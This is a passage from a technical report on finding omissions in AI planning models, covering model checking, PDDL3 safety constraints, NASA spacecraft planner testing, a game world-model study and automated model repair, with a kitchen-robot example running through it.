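The last state contains hot(pan) and on(pan, counter) but not heatproof(counter). The modeller finds the fault by checking why the model allowed the last action. The model checker has found a missing precondition without a reference model, because somebody specified the unsafe condition separately from the action.

Properties can also reveal missing delete effects. If put-down-pan no longer deletes clear(?s), the model contains a state in which a pan is on the trivet and the trivet is clear. A property that forbids this combination exposes the fault, but one that forbids two pans on one surface does so only if the problem has two pans. Pecheur similarly notes that in larger systems, a property that holds with four components might fail with five. A model checker searches a problem with particular objects, so finding no violation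 with one pan does not rule out a violation with two.

Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried this approach on planning models in 1998. They translated a small model of an autonomous robot by hand into the input languages of three model checkers, SMV, Spin and Murphi. According to Pecheur, they found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds, and the other two took about 30 seconds each. SMV is a *symbolic* model checker, which uses logical conditions to describe whole sets of states instead of listing them one by one. This suits planning models, where many different actions are often possible in each state. The translation left out the model's timing information, so the experiment could not reveal timing faults.

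The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Cesta and colleagues conclude that model checkers can typically handle only domains of moderate size. In *Automated testing of planning models*, Groce, Holzmann and colleagues describe a tool they built to translate a spacecraft planner's models for the model checker Spin. On a model as large as a real mission's, they report exploring "a large part" of the space of possible plans, so the unexplored part could still contain unsafe plans.

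If a model checker searches every state and finds no counterexample to a property, the property holds for the version of the model it searched. Pecheur notes that people often simplify a model to make the search feasible, and that finding no counterexample then leaves some doubt about the original. He therefore describes model checking as better at proving systems wrong than at proving them right.

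### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

The two-action counterexample above leaves the pan on the counter with the burner still on. That does not achieve the goal of the kitchen task, so a planner given the original task would never return this sequence. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, argue that such counterexamples waste time and can do harm. A designer who adds preconditions to eliminate them may block plans that the agent needs.

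They count a sequence as a valid counterexample only if it breaks the safety property, reaches the goal, and has no unnecessary actions. To search for one, they give the model checker a combined property, where p is the safety property, g is the goal and F means "at some point":

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

A counterexample to this formula must both violate the property p and reach the goal g. The model is also changed so that no action is possible once the goal holds. Otherwise, the program could reach the goal safely and then continue until it violated the property.

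Shrinah and Eder tested the method on a domain in which a diver photographs an underwater cave. Each swim and each photograph uses up a tank of oxygen. The safety property says that the diver must never be underwater, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach. With no goal specified, the model checker found a counterexample in which the diver swam in with a single tank and drowned. When the goal was just to take the photograph, the diver took it and then drowned. When the goal also required returning to the surface, the diver completed the mission, went back into the water and drowned. Once they also blocked actions after the goal was reached, no counterexample remained.

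They regard the first three results as false alarms. This is reasonable if every goal the planner receives includes the diver's return. The second result deserves more attention when a language model writes the problem files, because it might leave the diver's return out of the goal. The planner could then return the plan in the counterexample. A search without a goal also produces warnings about tasks nobody has thought of yet.

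Whether the faulty kitchen model, which lacks the heatproof precondition, passes the check depends on the goal. In the original task, any plan that puts the pan on the counter must pick it up again, and deleting those two actions leaves a shorter plan that still works. The model therefore has no valid counterexample for that task under Shrinah and Eder's definition. For the task with a cold pan on the trivet, the three-action plan that burns the counter is a valid counterexample.

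The model-checking procedure is slightly stricter than the definition. It rules out extra actions after the goal but not detours before it, so for the original task it could still return the plan that rests the hot pan on the counter. Returning that plan is useful if the planner doesn't look for the shortest plan, because it could take the same detour.

Shrinah and Eder accept that they must repeat the check for every goal, but they expect this to be manageable because the goals in an application tend to use only a few predicates. They ran experiments on artificial models with about a million states, a size they chose to stay within 10 GB of memory. When a model contained an error that could occur before the goal, their method examined more states than an ordinary search, because it had to continue from the error to the goal.

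### Safety constraints in PDDL3

As a PDDL3 constraint, the kitchen property would look like this:

```
(:constraints
  (always
    (forall (?p - pan ?s - surface)
      (not (and (hot ?p) (on ?p ?s)
                (not (heatproof ?s)))))))
```

A planner that supports this constraint returns only plans that satisfy it, even if put-down-pan has no heatproof precondition. In the task with the cold pan on the trivet, the constraint rules out the plan that burns the counter but allows the harmless five-action plan, which the original precondition rejected. The constraint works better here than the precondition because it describes the danger more exactly.

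Other constraints control the order of events. For example, (sometime-before (holding pan) (burner-off)) requires the burner to be off at some point before the robot holds the pan. The kitchen model accepts three orderings, and only the one that turns off the burner first satisfies this constraint, so the flame never burns with nothing above it.

Fan and colleagues use such constraints to prepare training data for language models that write plans. A planner solves problems with constraints, such as a rule that a ferry must never be overloaded, and they keep only the solutions that pass a check by VAL. The training examples therefore obey the written constraints, but a plan with a danger that no constraint covers will still pass.

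A planner can also check a model against a constraint by searching for a plan that breaks the constraint. Shrinah and Eder add the negation of the safety property to the problem, so that a valid plan must reach the goal and violate the property. If the planner finds such a plan, the model is unsafe for that goal. If it searches every possibility and finds none, every plan that reaches the goal in the model satisfies the property.

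A validator can check a plan by replaying it, but confirming that no such plan exists is much harder because the proof can be exponentially long. Wang and Abdulaziz address this for problems in which actions take time. They translate the problem into timed automata, which are simple machines with clocks, and search these with a model checker. A verified program then checks the model checker's evidence that no solution exists. They also prove their implementation of the translation correct, so a user doesn't have to trust the translation or the search.

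### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

A property can hold because the situation it describes never arises. Suppose the problem file leaves out hot(pan). The planner returns the same plans as before, but under the closed-world assumption the pan is now cold. The model checker therefore finds no state in which a hot pan stands on an unsuitable surface, even if put-down-pan lacks its heatproof precondition.

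In *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains* (2009), Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat present a tool that can expose this kind of empty success. They focused on *flight rules*, which are safety conditions for spacecraft and rovers. One such rule is that all scientific instruments must be stored while a rover is moving, which holds trivially if the rover never moves. At NASA's Ames Research Center, they had seen engineers check planning models against flight rules by hand, relying on their own expertise.

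PDVer turns each rule into a set of tests, which it writes as extra PDDL3 goals for an ordinary planner. The method comes from a testing standard for aircraft software, which requires tests to show that each basic condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. For the kitchen rule, one test would look for a plan that obeys the rule and puts a hot pan on a heatproof surface at some point. There, the rule holds because the surface is heatproof. If the file omits hot(pan), no plan can pass this test, and the failure shows that the rule never applied.

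A test can fail even when the domain is not at fault. Raimondi and colleagues tried PDVer on a rover domain from a planning competition, with the rule that a rover at a given location must eventually have an analysis of the rock there. The planner found no plan for a test that covered every location, because the problem didn't allow the rover to be at all of them. When the researchers limited the test to one location that the rover visits, the planner found a plan.

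A failed search is more worrying when the test looks for a plan that breaks a rule. The planner may have found no plan because none exists, or because it ran out of time or memory. Raimondi and colleagues call the second case potentially the most critical, since a user could take it as evidence that the model is safe. Finding a plan that breaks the rule is clear evidence of an error, provided the planner is sound.

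### Omissions that no stated property reveals

A model checker found the missing heatproof precondition because the model still had the predicates needed to state the danger. If the model had no heatproof predicate, a parser would reject the constraint shown above. That rejection would reveal the gap, but only to someone who already suspected that heat matters and tried to write the constraint.

An unmodelled effect is more misleading, because the user can state the property and be wrongly told that it holds. Suppose the model declares the predicate scorched, and the user requires that scorched(counter) never becomes true. If put-down-pan lacks both the heatproof precondition and the scorching effect, the model checker visits all eight states, finds scorched(counter) in none of them and reports success. If the action is given an effect that scorches any non-heatproof surface when the robot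 puts a hot pan on it, the same search returns the two-action counterexample.

A simple static check could catch this case by looking for forbidden facts that no action adds. The 2024 system already did the same for goal facts. If the user forbids scorched(counter) and no action in the model can scorch anything, the program could warn that the property has no effect. The modeller would still have to decide which action should cause the damage.

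The problem with the fire blanket behind the trivet is harder to detect. A user who knows about it could write a property that forbids the robot from fetching the blanket while anything is on the trivet, and a model checker would then find the plans that violate it. But if the same language model writes both the actions and the properties, it may well overlook the problem in both.

The table below shows what each check can detect when the preconditions are positive, a planner produced the plan from the same files, and the model checker can search every state. The last column covers both model checkers and planners that search for a plan violating a PDDL3 constraint.

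| Missing from the files | Parser and type checker | Consistency and reachability checks | Plan validator | Search for a broken safety property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a predicate that an action uses | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Add effect or initial fact that the goal depends on | No | Often | No, because there is no plan to check | No, but a search for the goal fails |
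| Precondition, with its predicate still in use elsewhere | No | Only if it leaves an initial fact unused | No | Yes, if someone states the danger |
| Delete effect | No | No | No | Yes, if someone forbids the resulting combination of facts |
| Initial fact that only the safety property uses, such as hot(pan) | No | No | No | No, but a PDVer test can show that the property was never put to use |
| Harmful effect that no action lists | No | Only with an added check for forbidden facts that no action adds | No | No, the property holds trivially |
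| Whole predicate | No | No | No | No, nobody can state the general property |
| Change that happens without an action, such as oil heating up | No | No | No | No, unless someone adds the process to the model |

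## Testing a planning model against the world

A program that reads only the planning model cannot tell the kitchen with the granite counter from the one with the laminate counter. To find the missing heatproof condition, a tester needs information from outside the model, which can come from written requirements, an expert, a simulator, or the result of carrying out a plan.

Most of these sources can have the same gap as the model. Requirements cover only what somebody thought to write down. An expert may know that laminate scorches but not think of it while reading an action about setting down pans. A simulator is itself a model, and if its author gave surfaces no heat limit, a hot pan won't damage any of them. Carrying out the plan tests it against real physics, but only in the situations that happen to arise, and people may not discover an omission until a pan has burnt the counter.

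Testers need both a good oracle and good coverage. A *test oracle* is a way to judge, independently of the model, whether a plan is acceptable. *Coverage* is how much of the range of possible situations the tests include. For example, testers will miss scorching if every test uses a cold pan or if the oracle checks only that the stove ends up clear.

### The Remote Agent's test oracle

In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent became the first AI agent to control a NASA spacecraft, Deep Space 1, a probe launched to test new technologies. Its planner ran on board, and nobody could review a plan before the spacecraft carried it out. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe how they tested the planner beforehand in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*. Engineers had written the planning model by hand, in a timeline-based notation instead of PDDL, but they faced the same problem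 of finding what the model left out.

The model listed activities and states, with rules connecting them. Each rule required any plan containing A to also contain some B at a certain time relative to A. For example, while the camera photographs an asteroid, the spacecraft must be pointing the camera at it. Leaving out such a rule is usually a permissive omission.

Smith and colleagues checked plans against these rules to confirm that the planner obeyed them. But they saw "little point in validating the model against itself", so the planning team also wrote a small, separate set of requirements in first-order logic, and spacecraft engineers reviewed English translations of them. A program then loaded each plan into a database and tested whether it met the requirements. If the model lacked the rule about pointing the camera but the requirements included it, the program would reject any plan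 to take a picture while facing the wrong way. A second, much simpler test checked whether the planner had found a plan within the time limit.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements might be incomplete and that the English translations might be wrong. The planning team could also have overlooked the same hazard in both the model and the requirements. The main protection against this was the engineers' review, which relied on the engineers noticing what was missing from a list.

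### Choosing the test cases

Smith and colleagues described each test with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera, the thrust goals and the time the spacecraft needs to turn. The planner had billions of possible inputs, so they used two methods to choose a manageable number.

The *all-values* tests started from a baseline known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) tests. When a test failed, the changed parameter was the obvious place to look for the cause. The *all-pairs* tests changed many parameters at once, so that every pair of values from different parameters appeared together in at least one test. The number of tests needed grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

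For a small example, take the kitchen model without its heatproof condition. The goal is a clear stove, and the planner happens to try the trivet before the counter. With three yes-or-no parameters there are eight situations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Pan on the stove | Counter | Trivet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hot | Laminate | Free | Pan goes on the trivet, no damage |
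| 2 | Hot | Granite | Occupied | Pan goes on the counter, no damage |
| 3 | Cold | Laminate | Occupied | Pan goes on the counter, no damage |
| 4 | Cold | Granite | Free | Pan goes on the trivet, no damage |

All four tests pass. The counter burns only when the pan is hot, the counter is laminate and the trivet is occupied, and no test combines all three conditions.

The Remote Agent tests comprised 126 all-pairs cases, 119 all-values cases and 22 cases for the planner's connections to other software. Smith and colleagues report 289 cases in total, although these sets add up to 267. Running and analysing the tests took about six work-weeks, of which the runs themselves took only half a day. Updating and debugging the tests and tools took three weeks, largely because the model and its interfaces kept changing, and reviewing the oracles' output took another week and a half. The oracles could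 report that a requirement had failed, but a person had to work out why.

The tests found these defects:

| Kind of defect | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found by the two sets together | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence (no plan in time) | 20 | 12 | 32 | 1 |
| Correctness (plan breaks a requirement) | 37 | 5 | 42 | 9 |
| Interface with other software | 25 | 3 | 28 | 24 |
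| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 129 | 64 |

The last column includes the interface tests and defects that developers came across while working. The two main sets found 88 percent of the known convergence and correctness defects, but only about half of the others. Nobody knows how many defects remained undetected, so these percentages may be too high.

The table also doesn't separate missing rules from incorrect ones. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives a rough idea of how many of the planner's problems involved its model. About 45 percent of the problem reports on the planner concerned its model of the spacecraft, and fewer than 10 percent concerned the general-purpose search engine.

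### Gaps in the Remote Agent tests

Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of coverage. Many parameters had very large or infinite ranges, and a test engineer chose values by intuition or used a high, a middle and a low one. One defect depended on the combination of three durations: the ion engine's start-up time, the time left until the next period for photographing asteroids, and the time needed to turn to the first asteroid. The all-pairs tests missed this defect, just as the four kitchen tests miss the burnt counter. The team found it by luck while integrating the software.

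The tests also focused on the goals the team expected to use in flight. In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project restricted how the Remote Agent could use the camera and the engine, so the team compressed a six-day scenario into two days. This removed the slack between activities and made planning harder. Smith and colleagues write in one place that the new goals exposed no new bugs, but in another that they caused new convergence failures. The second account fits better with Bernard and colleagues, who report many new problems in the last four months, mostly cases where the planner ran out of time.

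Some of those problems had a simpler cause. The tests assumed that the spacecraft could complete any turn within 20 minutes, but some turns could take over an hour. Running more tests within the assumed range would not have helped.

Late in the project, the team used its knowledge of the model to design better tests. There were 172,800 possible start times, one for each second of the two days. The team identified 25 at which the structure of the resulting plan would change, then ran 88 tests at, near and between them. The tests revealed two more bugs, and the analysis indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at only about 0.5 percent of start times.

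Smith and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by the share of the model's constraints that the tests exercise. This would help find untested constraints, but not constraints that the model lacks. A set of kitchen tests could exercise every condition of put-down-pan and score 100 percent without putting a hot pan near laminate. To look for omissions, a tester also needs a list of situations from a source other than the model, such as accident records or a survey of real kitchens.

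### The flight of the Remote Agent

Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one testbed with actual flight hardware. Most tests ran on simpler machines, with simulators that the Remote Agent team had written itself.

The flight experiment began on 17 May 1999. The planner produced a correct first plan, but it had to backtrack much more than in the ground test the day before. The engineers later found that the spacecraft and the testbed had different files of asteroid targets, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem from the one they had tested.

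The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine. A timing error in the program that carries out plans had left two of its processes waiting for each other. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the team had run the software about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. The team stopped the experiment with about 70 percent of its objectives met, and completed the rest in a new six-hour scenario on 21 May. During that run a message went missing, and the Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state, though this turned out to be harmless.

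The planner showed no fault in flight, which is encouraging. But the two runs lasted 35 hours in total and involved only a few plans, so a rare omission in the model could easily have gone undetected.

### Modelling errors on Earth Observing One

NASA's Earth Observing One satellite had been operating for about three years when a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) adapted planning software to run it. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team used the satellite's past to test the new planning model. They had the planner generate commands for old observation requests and compared these with the commands the ground team had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a constraint. The JPL team also compared the satellite's predicted states with its recorded measurements.

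Experts on each part of the satellite then listed ways the software could damage it, and the team added safeguards at several levels. One hazard was pointing the instruments at the sun with their covers open. The planner would schedule turns only when the covers were closed, the program that carried out the plan would not turn the satellite with them open, and the original flight software would put the satellite into a safe mode if both failed. An omission in the planning model alone would therefore not expose the instruments.

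The team built a safety monitor that read the actual commands and used it as an oracle. Its developers did not know the planning model, but they took the monitor's constraints from the same reviews that had shaped the model, so a hazard that the reviewers overlooked could be missing from both.

Testing just two values of every parameter would have required 2³⁶ cases, or over 68 billion. The team instead varied the parameters around a baseline, as the Remote Agent team had done, and simulated more than six years of operations in six months.

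Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005) report in *Safe Agents in Space* that modelling errors were the most common type of anomaly in flight. The tests had missed many of these errors because the simulators also contained incorrect assumptions about the satellite.

In July 2004, for example, the software failed to start sending images to the ground. Its model required the current and voltage of a radio transceiver to be at the correct level before the transceiver could be switched on, but those readings are valid only once it is on. The ground testbed had no transceiver, and the simulation kept the readings at their "on" values, so every test satisfied the mistaken precondition. Operators started the transmission by hand, and the team removed the precondition.

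Another error, in January 2005, came from the assumption that only the agent's own actions change the state. Operators had switched on the transceiver for an unscheduled contact. The planner had already scheduled a later contact, but its model allowed it to switch the transceiver on for that contact only if the transceiver was off. It therefore deleted the later contact, and didn't restore it after the operators switched the transceiver off again.

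Both errors made the software do too little, and people noticed because an expected transmission didn't happen. Tran and colleagues describe only four anomalies in detail, so these cases don't show how common permissive errors were. A permissive error could also have gone unnoticed if another layer blocked the command or the dangerous situation never arose. The software later ran the satellite around the clock, and by August 2005 it had completed over 3,000 more observations, according to JPL.

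### A game model that passes its test and loses

In games, researchers can measure the effect of a single omission exactly, because they have the true rules. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, July 2026) does this with world models written as Python programs. As in the work of Lehrach and colleagues, a language model writes each program from a game's rules and some sample play. A program passes the test if it agrees with the true rules on every move in a sample of games between random players. A planner then uses the program to choose moves.

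The main experiment used a small relative of chess, played on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Under the incomplete version of the rules, such a game is a draw. The extra rule decided only 2.5 percent of random games. But games between planners lasted much longer, and in one comparison 43 percent reached the move limit, compared with 3 percent of random games.

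Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete program by hand to isolate the effect of the rule. A planner using it played 2,400 games against an identical planner with the true rules. Its win rate was 0.404, counting each draw as half a win. When both planners had the true rules, the rate over another 2,400 games was 0.495. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.384 to 0.424 and 0.475 to 0.515, do not overlap.

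Programs written by a language model did worse. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules, and nine passed the test with 100 percent accuracy. Those nine had a win rate of only 0.345, perhaps because they had other flaws. They passed without the extra rule ever coming up in the sample. When the rule did come up, the program failed the test every time, so the problem was the sample's coverage rather than the oracle.

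A more detailed accuracy score would have given little warning. Programs that omitted the rule still agreed with the true game on at least 98 percent of the states the planner visited. The few states they got wrong had little effect on the average but decided many of the games.

### The chance of missing an omission

Suppose each test run has probability r of triggering the missing rule, and the runs are independent. One run fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r. The chance that all N runs fail to trigger it is the product of N such factors:

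P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ

When r is small, this is close to e^(−Nr), which falls to 5 percent when N is about 3/r. A rule that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many runs.

| Chance of triggering the rule per run | Missed by 20 runs | Missed by 100 runs | Missed by 1,000 runs | Runs needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | Almost never | 29 |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% | Almost never | 119 |
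| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

The move-limit rule is close to the middle row. With the 40 sample games that Aguilar Martín typically used, the chance of missing the rule was 36 percent.

These figures are for one omission. If a model has ten independent omissions, each with a 2.5 percent chance of appearing in a run, there is a 56 percent chance that at least one will not appear in 100 runs.

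Repeats of earlier runs don't count towards N. The Remote Agent team repeated its planner tests for every software release, which was good for catching newly introduced bugs. But if the tests missed an omission the first time, they would probably miss it again when repeated unchanged.

After N runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of failure per run is below about 3/N. For example, 3,000 runs without the Remote Agent's timing error would put the chance of that error below about 0.1 percent per run. This limit applies only under the conditions of the tests, however, and the error appeared within a day in space.

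Aguilar Martín calculates the expected harm by multiplying the chance of a miss by the harm the omission causes. In the main experiment, the omission lowered the win rate by 0.091. With 40 sample games, the chance of a miss is 0.36, so the expected drop in win rate is about 0.091 × 0.36, or 0.03. The calculation assumes that the language model will encode any rule that appears in the sample, but the experiments on repair showed that it often doesn't.

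### Why planners reach states that random tests miss

When players move at random in the small chess game, one of them usually loses its general early. Planners protect their generals, so their games run to the move limit. In general, reaching a distant state may require a long series of particular choices. If each choice has b options and only one path of d choices leads to the state, a random run reaches it with probability b⁻ᵈ. A planner that expects to benefit from the state will make those choices every time.

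Aguilar Martín built an artificial game, Beacon, to show how large the difference can be. Random players reach its final stage about once in 65,000 games, and competent players always reach it. A program that gave wrong answers only at that stage passed 2,000 random test games, with no errors in 8,156 checks, and then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a planner that had the true rules was enough to expose the fault.

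A permissive omission can also steer the planner toward plans that rely on it. In the kitchen task with a cold pan on the trivet, for example, the shortest plan burns the counter. A tester who runs the planner's own plans on that task will find the fault at once if the counter is laminate and someone checks it afterwards.

Random tests don't always miss errors that matter to planners. Aguilar Martín tried several extra rules for Connect Four and found none that was both rare in random play and important to planners. In small games with complete rules, the programs that passed the random test were also correct, or very nearly so, in the states that planners visited. For tic-tac-toe, a search of all 5,478 reachable states confirmed that the program had no errors that could affect a planner. The study used the chess variant to look deliberately for errors that random tests miss, so it doesn't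 establish how often they occur.

### Examples did not teach the missing rule

Tests on games played by planners showed that the incomplete programs were wrong. Aguilar Martín then tried to repair them by giving the language model examples of moves where the extra rule applied. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 models received 54 such examples from real games and had 12 rounds to correct their programs. Accuracy on the test stalled at 96 percent, and the programs still lacked the rule. When given 120 artificial examples, the larger model damaged parts of its program that had been correct, and its accuracy fell to 0.4 percent.

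When the written rules included the missing rule, GPT-5.4 mini encoded it on the first attempt, and the resulting program played about as well as a program with the true rules. Aguilar Martín concludes that the language models were translating rules into code instead of inferring them from examples.

If the rule never appears in the sample, no learner can tell from the sample alone whether the rule exists, because programs with and without it give identical results on every sampled move. Only the description or prior knowledge can favour the correct program. The chance that the rule never appears is again (1 − r)ᴺ.

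More surprisingly, the programs lacked the rule even when the samples contained it. This happened in all 120 attempts, with up to 200 games in the first sample and new games at each revision. Aguilar Martín found that the error messages in this experiment had cut off the expected results, so the language models had little information about their mistakes. With complete messages, all 12 new programs still lacked the rule, although nine had corrected nearly everything else.

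One explanation is that the language models gave more weight to the description than to the data. In a small additional test, a Claude Sonnet model examined the conflicting positions and concluded that its program "already matched the specification". That would be reasonable if the specification were complete, but here it was incomplete, so the program kept the omission. The evidence comes mostly from the GPT-5.4 family and a single missing rule, with a few attempts by other models. Aguilar Martín leaves open whether stronger language models could infer such rules.

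These results fit those of Guan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 could correct each error after users described it in plain English. A failed test may therefore be more useful if a person first works out the missing rule and states it in words. In the kitchen example, telling the model that "laminate counters scorch under hot pans" would probably help more than giving it a list of burnt counters.

### From games to physical hazards

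The formula (1 − r)ᴺ applies to physical tests if the runs are independent and each has the same chance of triggering the omission. What physical tests sample also differs from what a planner seeks out. For example, a household robot's planner will repeat a harmful shortcut whenever the model makes it look efficient, even without an opponent to exploit the error.

In the game experiments, a program could check every move against the true rules with almost no effort. Physical tests have no such perfect oracle. In a kitchen, somebody must notice the damage, and some of it is hidden or slow to appear. If a tester notices the problem with probability q when it occurs, the chance of missing it over N runs becomes (1 − rq)ᴺ. With r = 2.5 percent and q = 50 percent, the tester has a 28 percent chance of missing the problem over 100 runs, compared with 8 percent for a tester who always notices it.

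Aguilar Martín could measure r because the missing rule was known. For an omission that nobody has thought of, r is unknown, and it depends on where the tests take place. If a laboratory has only granite counters, the chance of scorching one is zero, so no number of runs will reveal the missing condition. The 20-minute limit on turns had this effect in the Remote Agent tests, and so did the simulated transceiver readings on Earth Observing One.

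Physical runs also take time and can cause the harm they are meant to detect. Unlike a lost game, a single failed kitchen test could start a fire. At ten minutes each, the roughly 3,000 runs needed for r = 0.1 percent would take 500 hours. A simulator is much faster, but it can test only for hazards that its author included.

A tester who suspects a hazard can raise r by setting up the situation, with a hot pan, a laminate counter and an occupied trivet. A heat sensor can protect the counter from burning. This doesn't help with hazards that nobody suspects, such as a fire blanket behind the trivet. Testing in 100 different kitchens is likely to reveal more of those than running 100 tests in the same one, because each kitchen has objects and arrangements that the tester didn't choose.

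## Repairing a model from plans that should work or fail

After a test burns the counter, a modeller knows that the planning model is wrong but has to work out which line to change. *Model repair* is the automatic search for such changes. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025), in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning*, define it as refining a model until it satisfies a set of constraints. A constraint might be that some task has a solution, or that a particular plan works, fails or is the best one available.

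Most methods in the survey either make an unsolvable task solvable or use example plans. Making a task solvable addresses only restrictive omissions, so a program needs other evidence to find a missing precondition.

### Good plans and bad plans

Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, give a program a flawed domain file, some *positive plans* ("good plans" below) that work in the world, and some *negative plans* ("bad plans" below) that the flawed model accepts but that fail in the world. The user also identifies the step that fails in each bad plan.

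An edit adds one predicate to the preconditions or effects of an action schema, or removes one. The predicate's variables must be among the schema's own parameters. A solution is a set of edits after which:

- every good plan is executable and reaches its goal
- in every bad plan whose step i fails, steps 1 to i − 1 are applicable and step i is not

The program looks for the smallest such set, to keep as much of the original model as possible.

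Lin and colleagues had robots in mind, and when a robot fails, the failing step is usually easy to identify. If a robot arm cannot reach a block, the pick-up action fails and the robot can report it. The burnt counter fits this format less well, because the robot sets the pan down successfully. A user can still mark that step as one the model should forbid, but someone must first notice the damage and trace it to the right action.

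### One bad plan in the kitchen

In the faulty kitchen model, put-down-pan lacks the precondition heatproof(?s), but the predicate still exists and the initial state still lists the stove and the trivet as heatproof. The user supplies one good plan for the original task: pick up the pan, set it on the trivet, then turn off the burner. The faulty model already accepts this plan because it accepts every plan that the correct model accepts. The program therefore makes no edits, however many good plans the user supplies.

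The user then adds a bad plan, from the task in which a cold pan stands on the trivet:

1. turn-off-burner
2. pick-up-pan, the hot pan from the stove
3. put-down-pan, the hot pan on the counter (this step should fail)

The faulty model allows all three steps, so the program now has something to repair. Nine single edits would block step 3 and leave the first two steps applicable. The table shows whether the original task's good plans still work after each edit.

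| Edit | Good plan with the burner turned off last | Good plan with the burner turned off first |
|---|---|---|
| put-down-pan requires heatproof(?s) | Works | Works |
| put-down-pan requires burner-on | Works | Fails |
| put-down-pan forbids burner-off | Works | Fails |
| put-down-pan forbids hot(?p) | Fails | Fails |
| put-down-pan requires hand-free | Fails | Fails |
| put-down-pan requires on(?p, ?s) | Fails | Fails |
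| put-down-pan forbids holding(?p) | Fails | Fails |
| put-down-pan forbids clear(?s) | Fails | Fails |
| pick-up-pan no longer adds holding(?p) | Fails | Fails |

The user has supplied only the plan in the middle column, so three edits fit. Two of them in effect let the robot set a pan down only while the burner is lit. This blocks the bad plan but does not protect the counter, because the planner can still have the robot pick up the hot pan, set it on the counter and turn off the burner last, which also takes three actions.

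Adding the good plan in the last column leaves only the heatproof edit. So once there is a bad plan to explain, good plans help by ruling out repairs that are too strict or irrelevant.

### Finding the smallest repair

Trying every combination of edits would take far too long in a realistic model. Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, use a method from the diagnosis of faulty machines. They define a *conflict* as a set of edits of which every solution must include at least one. A *hitting set* contains at least one edit from each conflict. The program repeats three steps:

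1. Find the smallest hitting set for the conflicts known so far. At the start there are none, so this set is empty.
2. Apply its edits and replay all the example plans.
3. Stop if every plan works or fails as it should. Otherwise, derive a new conflict from each plan that does not, and go back to step 1.

In the kitchen example, the program starts with no edits and finds that step 3 of the bad plan is applicable. The resulting conflict contains the nine edits in the table and some others that would work only in combination. If the program then tries the edit that requires a free hand, the bad plan fails as it should, but the good plan fails too, because the robot's hand isn't free while it holds a pan.

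The next conflict is conditional. If put-down-pan requires a free hand, pick-up-pan must leave the hand free. Satisfying this would take a second edit, so the program first tries the other single edits until it reaches one of the three that fit.

Every solution satisfies every conflict, so the smallest hitting set is never larger than the smallest solution. The first hitting set that passes all the examples is therefore a smallest possible repair. If several repairs are equally small, the program returns an arbitrary one. In the kitchen, it might return the rule about the lit burner.

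The 2023 version accepts only plans that should work, and it never adds preconditions, since an extra condition cannot make a rejected plan work. Lin and colleagues planted errors in 38 domains and paired each faulty domain with a plan, which gave 5,460 problems. The program solved all but one within half a second. About 73 percent of its edits undid a planted error, but the planted errors included no missing preconditions, which this version could not have found.

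*A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) solves the same problem with a general constraint solver. The user can leave parts of the good plan open, for example by saying that the robot sets the pan on some surface without naming the surface. This method doesn't add preconditions either.

### Results with bad plans

The 2025 version takes bad plans as input and can add preconditions. In one test, Lin and colleagues removed the condition "clear", which means that nothing is on top of a block, from three Blocksworld actions. The program found no repair when given only good plans, but it corrected every planted error in all five runs when given bad plans as well. The result was the same in a domain about a robot with grippers. In a second faulty version of Blocksworld, adding bad plans raised the share of planted errors corrected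 from 30 to 100 percent.

Random errors were much harder to repair. Lin and colleagues planted them in 15 domains, making some actions too permissive and others too restrictive. Averaged over the domains, the share of errors corrected (recall) rose from 26 percent with good plans alone to 44 percent with both good and bad plans. The share of edits that corrected an error (precision) hardly changed, going from 70 to 67 percent.

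By design, each repaired model agreed with every example plan, but on average more than half of the planted errors remained. In the card game Freecell, the program had 62 plans that should work and 120 that should fail, and it corrected only 55 percent of the errors. Some errors probably made no difference to any example. For others, a different edit explained the examples equally well or with fewer changes, as with the lit burner in the kitchen.

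Lin and colleagues also got bad plans in a way that a modeller can't. They had a planner search for plans that were valid in the faulty domain but invalid in the correct one. This search requires the correct domain, which a modeller trying to repair a faulty one doesn't have.

Lin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given number of edits is enough to repair a model is *NP-complete* for models without variables, even with bad plans alone. A computer can check a proposed repair quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. In the experiments, the program still repaired almost all of the 15 domains within 100 seconds.

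### Rules in place of examples

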